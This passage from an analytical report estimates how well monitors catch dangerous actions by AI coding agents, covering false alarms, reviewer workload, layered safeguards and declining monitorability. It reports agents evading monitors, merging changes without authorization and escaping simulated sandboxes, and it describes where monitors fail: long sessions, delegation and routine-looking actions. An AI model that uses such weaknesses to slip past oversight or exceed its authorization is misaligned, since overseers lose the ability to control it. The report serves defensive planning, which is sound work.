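| Monitors, clear cases | Planted or synthetic dangerous actions | Anthropic; Trębacz and colleagues; Apollo Research | 89% to 93% |
| Monitor, real overeager actions | 52 actions that somebody noticed | Anthropic | 83% |
| Monitor, ambiguous requests | Permitted and forbidden targets with similar names | Ji and colleagues | 30% of what it saw, 19% of all |

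Catch rates for monitors alone range from 19% to 93%, so knowing who or what does the checking is not enough to predict the rate. A company should start from the row whose test conditions most resemble those of its own accidents.

### Why most flags are false alarms

Catch rates leave out false alarms, which determine how much work a monitor creates for people. If a monitor reviewed 10,000 actions with the rates that Anthropic measured for auto mode, it would miss 17% of the dangerous actions and block 0.4% of the harmless ones.

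| | 10 dangerous actions in 10,000 | 1 dangerous action in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions caught, on average | 8.3 | 0.83 |
| Dangerous actions missed, on average | 1.7 | 0.17 |
| False alarms | 40 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 17%, or one in six | 2%, or one in 49 |

The monitor is equally good in both columns, but its flags are worth much less when danger is rarer. The general rule is

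odds that a flag is correct = odds of danger before the flag × catch rate / false-positive rate.

Here the last two terms come to 0.83/0.004, or about 208. A flag is therefore strong evidence of danger, but it raises starting odds of 1 to 9,999 only to about 1 to 48.

The base-rate fallacy is the mistake of ignoring the starting odds. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) illustrates it with a medical test that is 99% accurate for both sick and healthy people. If one person in 10,000 has the disease, someone who tests positive has about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

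Axelsson then applied this to software that looks for break-ins. A small computer installation might produce a million log records a day, of which two break-ins account for 20. Even a detector that caught all 20 would need a false-positive rate of about one in 100,000 for 67% of its alarms to be correct. Lowering its catch rate to 70% would reduce that share only to 58%, so the false-positive rate matters far more.

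The same is true of agent monitors. If 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous, catching all of them would raise the share of correct flags from 17% to 20%. Halving the false-positive rate instead would raise it to 29%.

It is hard to say which column is closer to ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitors in about 2% of them, including agents that merged changes without authorization. If each session had 100 actions and each affected session had one dangerous action, one action in 5,000 would be dangerous, and about one flag in 25 would be correct.

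The requests in OpenAI's snapshot could have been even less dangerous. Its reviewer denied 7 of 720 requests, but it also denied 0.9% of requests that users had approved. If 0.9% were its false-positive rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 harmless requests.

Test sets make a monitor's flags look much more reliable. *SNARE* (2026) describes a benchmark designed to provoke overeager behavior, which occurred in about one in five of its harmless tasks. If one action in five were dangerous, 98% of auto mode's flags would be correct.

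The fallacy also has a reverse form. In the first column, 99.98% of the actions that the monitor allows are harmless. That figure alone doesn't show that the monitor works, because 99.9% of the actions were harmless before the monitor checked them.

### Staffing for false alarms

Suppose a company's agents send 100,000 actions a day to this monitor, and a person spends five minutes on each flag. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the monitor raises about 483 flags a day. Reviewing them takes 40 hours, which is full-time work for five people. If one in 10,000 is dangerous, the monitor still raises 408 flags, which take 34 hours to review. The review time per dangerous action found rises from about half an hour to four hours.

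The workload therefore depends mostly on the number of actions and the false-positive rate. A company can estimate this workload by running the monitor on a few days of ordinary traffic, even if it doesn't yet know its base rate.

Reviewers may also stop taking the flags seriously. Axelsson found no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms, but studies of power stations, factories and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting a device if half its alarms were false. A monitor that is right one time in six has a much higher share of false alarms than that.

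Axelsson's detectors raised alarms for a person to investigate, but auto mode has already blocked whatever it flags, so people can leave most flags unread. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* argues that acting on every alarm costs too much and that ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. It proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond. A company running agents could have someone read a session only after its second or third flag, and also read a random sample of the sessions with a single flag.

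A program could also look up facts before a person sees the flag. If checking who owns the target cleared three quarters of the false alarms and none of the correct flags, the share of flags that are correct would rise from 17% to 45% in the first column.

### Five layers in one deployment

The catch rate of the monitor is only one factor in how much harm lasts. Suppose a company's agents propose a million actions a month, of which 100 would do harm. Some of the 100 reach the monitor, which flags some of those and holds them until a person upholds or releases each block. For the harmful actions that still run, a small first batch prevents some of the damage, and people undo some of the rest. The result is

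lasting harm = harmful actions × (1 − coverage × catch rate × share of correct flags upheld) × (1 − share prevented by the first batch) × (1 − share undone).

| | Favorable | Unfavorable | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 95% | 64% | Judgment; measured by Ji and colleagues |
| Catch rate of the monitor | 90% | 30% | Measured on clear cases; measured on ambiguous requests |
| Correct flags that a person upholds | 95% | 70% | Judgment |
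| Remaining harm that the first batch prevents | 30% | 5% | Judgment |
| Remaining harm that people undo | 90% | 50% | Judgment |
| **Lasting harm, from 100 harmful actions** | **1.3** | **41** | Calculated |

In the favorable case, the checks stop 81 of the 100 actions, the first batch reduces the remaining 19 to about 13, and people undo all but 1.3 of those. In the unfavorable case, the checks stop only 13, the first batch reduces the other 87 to 82, and people undo half of those, leaving 41.

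To see which assumption matters most, change one at a time and keep the rest.

| Assumption changed | Favorable case, made worse | Unfavorable case, made better |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.3 | 41 |
| Coverage | 3.2 | 38 |
| Catch rate of the monitor | 5.1 | 28 |
| Flags upheld | 2.8 | 39 |
| First batch | 1.8 | 30 |
| Undo | 6.6 | 8 |

Undo makes the largest difference in both directions. It applies to everything that gets past coverage, the monitor and the person who reviews flags, whereas improving one of those three does little if another is poor. In the unfavorable case, better undo alone reduces lasting harm to about 8, while improving the other three together reduces it to about 9.

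This ranking depends on the assumed ranges, and the range for undo is a guess. If an agent mainly sends email, people may be able to undo almost none of the harm, in which case the monitor matters most. The formula also requires each layer's rate on the harm that got past the earlier layers. People may take longer to notice an action that the monitor missed because it looked routine, and the backup may be gone by then. Multiplying average rates would then give too optimistic a result, as it does for two reviewers who miss the same things.

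Human review of flags can't raise the catch rate in this design, because the reviewer sees only actions that the monitor has already blocked. Without the reviewer, lasting harm in the favorable case would fall from 1.3 to 1.0. The reviewer helps by releasing harmless actions, so a company could limit releases to flagged actions that are holding up someone's work.

The number of harmful actions that agents attempt matters as much as any safeguard. If agents attempted ten times as many, every result in the table would be ten times higher. An agent's design affects how many it attempts. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a research survey, reports a benchmark in which agents in permissive products such as Claude Code and Codex took unrequested actions substantially more often than agents in OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

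### Planning ranges by type of action

A company can narrow its estimate by sorting its likely accidents into types. These ranges apply to actions that reach the monitor.

| Type of action | Example | Measured | Planning range (judgment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly destructive | Deleting a team's cloud storage | 89% to 93% | 80% to 95% |
| Ambiguous in scope | Deleting a colleague's branch with a similar name | 30% in the stress test, 83% in real sessions | 30% to 70% |
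| Harmful only in context | Deleting a file that another team's monthly report needs | No better than chance if the deciding fact is missing | 0% to 30% |

For clearly destructive actions, the range starts below the measurements because the tests used planted or synthetic cases, which may be easier to recognize than real accidents. For ambiguous actions, both measurements are probably too extreme, because one test counted only overreach that somebody noticed and the other was deliberately hard.

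Some actions are harmful only because of a fact that the monitor doesn't have. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, gives an upper limit for what any monitor can then achieve. In terms of the rates used here,

catch rate − false-positive rate ≤ D,

where D measures how different harmful and harmless records look to the monitor. D is 0 if the two kinds of record are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. At D = 0, a monitor that blocks 0.4% of harmless actions can catch only 0.4% of harmful ones, however capable it is.

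Xu tested this with an assistant that sometimes gave a customer another customer's data, such as the wrong delivery address. Both addresses came from the same list, so nothing in the conversation showed which was right. Half the answers were correct and half were leaked, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. Nine models averaged 50.5%.

Six of the models then received the correct address from the company's records. They caught an average of 68.2% of the harmful actions with the address alone, and 100% when the instructions also told them to compare the two addresses. A company can therefore catch many more harmful actions of this type if it works out which fact matters, retrieves it and tells the monitor how to use it. The 0% to 30% range applies to companies that haven't done this. Xu used artificial conversations and older models, but the upper limit applies to newer models too.

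In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the monitor blocked safe and unsafe actions about equally often. This result fits the same pattern, although the test can't show whether the monitor lacked information or failed to use it.

If 30% of a company's harmful actions are clearly destructive, 50% are ambiguous and 20% are harmful only in context, the planning ranges give a catch rate of 39% to 70% for the actions the monitor sees. Multiplying by coverage of 64% to 95% gives an overall rate of 25% to 66%, the estimate at the start of this section. The mix is invented, so a company should replace it with one based on its own incidents. For irreversible actions, it should plan with the low end of the range.

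### Stronger monitors and longer tasks

Two results described earlier give good reason to expect higher catch rates. More powerful models did better in OpenAI's tests, and auto mode missed fewer synthetic attacks once it received more information.

Better instructions can help a monitor even without new information. In another of Xu's tests, the leaked value was plainly the wrong kind, such as a blood type where an address should be. A 20-line program identified every case, but the models averaged only about 60%. Adding one sentence about whether the value was the right kind for the field raised the average for seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%.

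A monitor also gets several chances to catch harm that takes several steps. OpenAI's reviewer rejected at least one action in 96.1% of the runs in a benchmark called MonitoringBench. A monitor gets only one chance to catch an accident that takes a single command.

Longer tasks are the main reason to expect lower catch rates. In *Paranoid Monitors*, Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) tested monitors on simulated bank transfers. In records of more than 30,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), standard monitors rated harmless runs as more suspicious than malicious ones. Xu found that when monitors had the information and instructions they needed, two of seven models got worse in longer sessions, by up to 39 points, while the rest held steady or improved.

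In Anthropic's tester study, auto mode's catch rate stayed flat as sessions got longer, but an agent that works overnight can produce a far longer record than a tester's session does. A company should therefore plant some of its test cases late in its longest sessions.

Long tasks often also involve delegation, which can hide what the user authorized. When one agent assigns work to another, the second agent receives the instruction as if it came from the user, so everything it does can look authorized. Anthropic's monitor checks the instruction when the first agent gives it, while it is still recognizable as that agent's own choice.

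The other reason is that agents' reasoning is becoming harder to read. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) says some are weakening faster than the institute expected. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any steps, solved math problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. It puts the limit for models tested earlier at about 6 minutes and says OpenAI expects the trend to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more capable, though its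 measures are imperfect.

OpenAI's after-the-fact monitor reads the agent's reasoning, so it would have less evidence if an agent mistook a production database for a test copy without mentioning the assumption there. Auto mode never reads the reasoning, so the omission wouldn't affect it.

AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and AISI tested a version with its safeguards off. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. Although deliberate escapes are a poor guide to accidents, this suggests that simple, routine-looking actions are easier to miss, as in the stress test by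 Ji and colleagues.

For accidents, a company can assume a catch rate near the top of each range if its agents do short tasks and its monitor receives facts about owners and backups. If its agents run overnight under a monitor that depends on their written reasoning, it should assume a rate near the bottom and take more care to ensure that it can undo their actions.
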